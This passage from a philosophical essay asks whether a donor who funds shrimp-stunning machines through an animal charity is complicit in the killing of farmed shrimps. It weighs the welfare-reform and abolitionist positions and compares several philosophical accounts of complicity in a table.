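The philosopher Peter Singer has long defended welfare reforms. In 2005 he and a group of animal organisations wrote to the supermarket chain Whole Foods to support its new standards for farm animals, and Francione has often cited the letter as an example of what he opposes. Singer argues that animals are suffering now, that reforms can reduce their suffering, and that rejecting reforms would not bring abolition closer. The political theorist Robert Garner gives a different argument for reform in *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), which he wrote with Francione. He holds that animals have a right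 not to suffer at our hands, though their claim to life is weaker than ours, so a reform that reduces suffering gives them something we owe them.

Garner's answer will persuade only people who share his view about animals' lives. Singer's answer is more useful to the donor, because she can accept it even if she thinks the killing is as bad as Francione does. But his answer depends on a prediction about abolition that neither side can establish.

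Even if Singer is right about that, Francione has a point about the charity's marketing. A negotiator who gets blankets for hostages has to be civil to the kidnappers, and nobody would call her their partner, but people might if she also helped them collect the ransom. The charity does help producers find customers for dead shrimps, though that help may be justified. It could say that retailers' demand persuades producers to stun, and Animal Charity Evaluators' findings support this.

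The charity is the donor's agent, so on Bazargan-Forward's account she may be partly answerable for what it foreseeably does to get shrimps stunned, even though she didn't write the press release. She can ask the charity to avoid language that recommends the product, and can say herself that she opposes the killing.

Hsiung thinks the campaign is too narrow. He says it concentrates on slaughter and eyestalk removal and does too little about crowding, filthy water and transport. He also objects that it leaves out wild shrimps, which he says trawlers catch by the tens of trillions, and that it considers only suffering when shrimps may also be capable of joy. He warns that, at worst, narrow campaigns may entrench a much larger problem in exchange for small gains. Yet in the same newsletter he urges readers to donate and promises to give $100 himself.

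Hsiung's position is consistent. He thinks that the benefit to shrimps is real, that entrenchment is only a possible danger, and that the campaign is moving people in the right direction. He also thinks its supporters should aim higher, which is a different complaint from Francione's.

### Whether to fund abolition instead

Hsiung also thinks narrow campaigns leave strategies for abolishing the whole system unused. If he is right, and a dollar spent on ending shrimp farming would do more good than a dollar spent on stunning, a donor who wants to do as much good as possible should give to abolition. But even if she could have spent the money better, that doesn't mean her gift to stunning contributes to any deaths.

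If failing to fund abolition made the donor complicit, people who gave nothing would be in a worse position than she is. Someone who spends the same $100 on a concert has also failed to fund abolition, and hasn't spared any shrimp pain. Gardner allows that failing to prevent a wrong can sometimes make a person an accomplice, but this would apply at least as much to the concertgoer as to the donor who pays for stunning.

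The charity also helps small farmers in India to clean their ponds and keep fewer shrimps in them. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that this prevents several times as much suffering per dollar as stunning does, though the estimates are very uncertain. If they are right, stunning may not be the best use of a donation even within this charity, but that would not make donors to stunning more complicit in slaughter than donors to pond cleaning.

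The choice between stunning and abolition bears on complicity if stunning sets abolition back, because the donor has then contributed to the later killings. The critic has to show that stunning prolongs shrimp farming, not just that the money would have achieved more elsewhere. If the critic shows this, giving a second $100 to abolition may be a good way to repair some of the harm, but the donor can't make up for it simply by doing so.

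### What the accounts of complicity imply

The accounts of complicity apply here only if killing shrimps for food is wrong, so let us assume that it is. Accomplice law doesn't apply, because the killing is legal. The philosophical accounts lead to different conclusions about the donor, mainly because they differ on how small contributions and good purposes affect complicity.

| Account | The donor who pays for a stunner | What would change the verdict |
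|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin | Probably complicit to a small degree, because she knowingly supports a programme that may help producers sell shrimps; she has a case to answer | No realistic chance that the programme adds deaths: not complicit |
| Mellema | Does not enable the killing; facilitates it, and is blameworthy, if stunning makes it easier or more likely | Good evidence that stunning only moves sales between farms: not an accomplice |
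| Kutz | Not complicit, because she does not intend to take part in the killing; the charity's staff are closer to it when they help to run a harvest | Paying for a machine that stuns and kills: at least closer to taking part |
| Bazargan-Forward | Authorises the charity to have shrimps stunned, not to have them killed; may answer for careless stunning and foreseeable marketing | Giving in order to help producers sell more: could be liable for the extra deaths |
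| Donohue | Not complicit by paying, since someone who condemned the killing might well pay | Telling people that stunned shrimps are fine to eat: complicit if they then buy them |

Lepora and Goodin judge a donor to the shrimp programme more harshly than the donor in the basic case, because they count potential contributions and she can't rule one out when producers' customers advertise the stunning. But their verdict is still mild, and she can answer it by pointing to the pain she prevents, if she does prevent it.

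So the doubts about stunning matter, even though they don't directly affect whether the donor contributes to the killing. If the machines make shrimps unconscious, the benefit may justify a small contribution to sales. If they only keep shrimps still, she has helped the producers and done nothing for the animals. Brain recordings at the voltages and durations that farms use would help to settle whether the machines work, although researchers would still have to work out how to interpret them.

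The effect on the number of deaths is harder to measure. Researchers could compare total shrimp sales at supermarkets that adopted stunning early with sales at similar ones that adopted it later. If the early adopters sold more, researchers would need to check whether those supermarkets had drawn customers from other shops. A donor who can't wait for the results can ask the charity which producers would have bought a stunner anyway, and whether it would let producers promise to stun a share of their harvest instead of a minimum tonnage.
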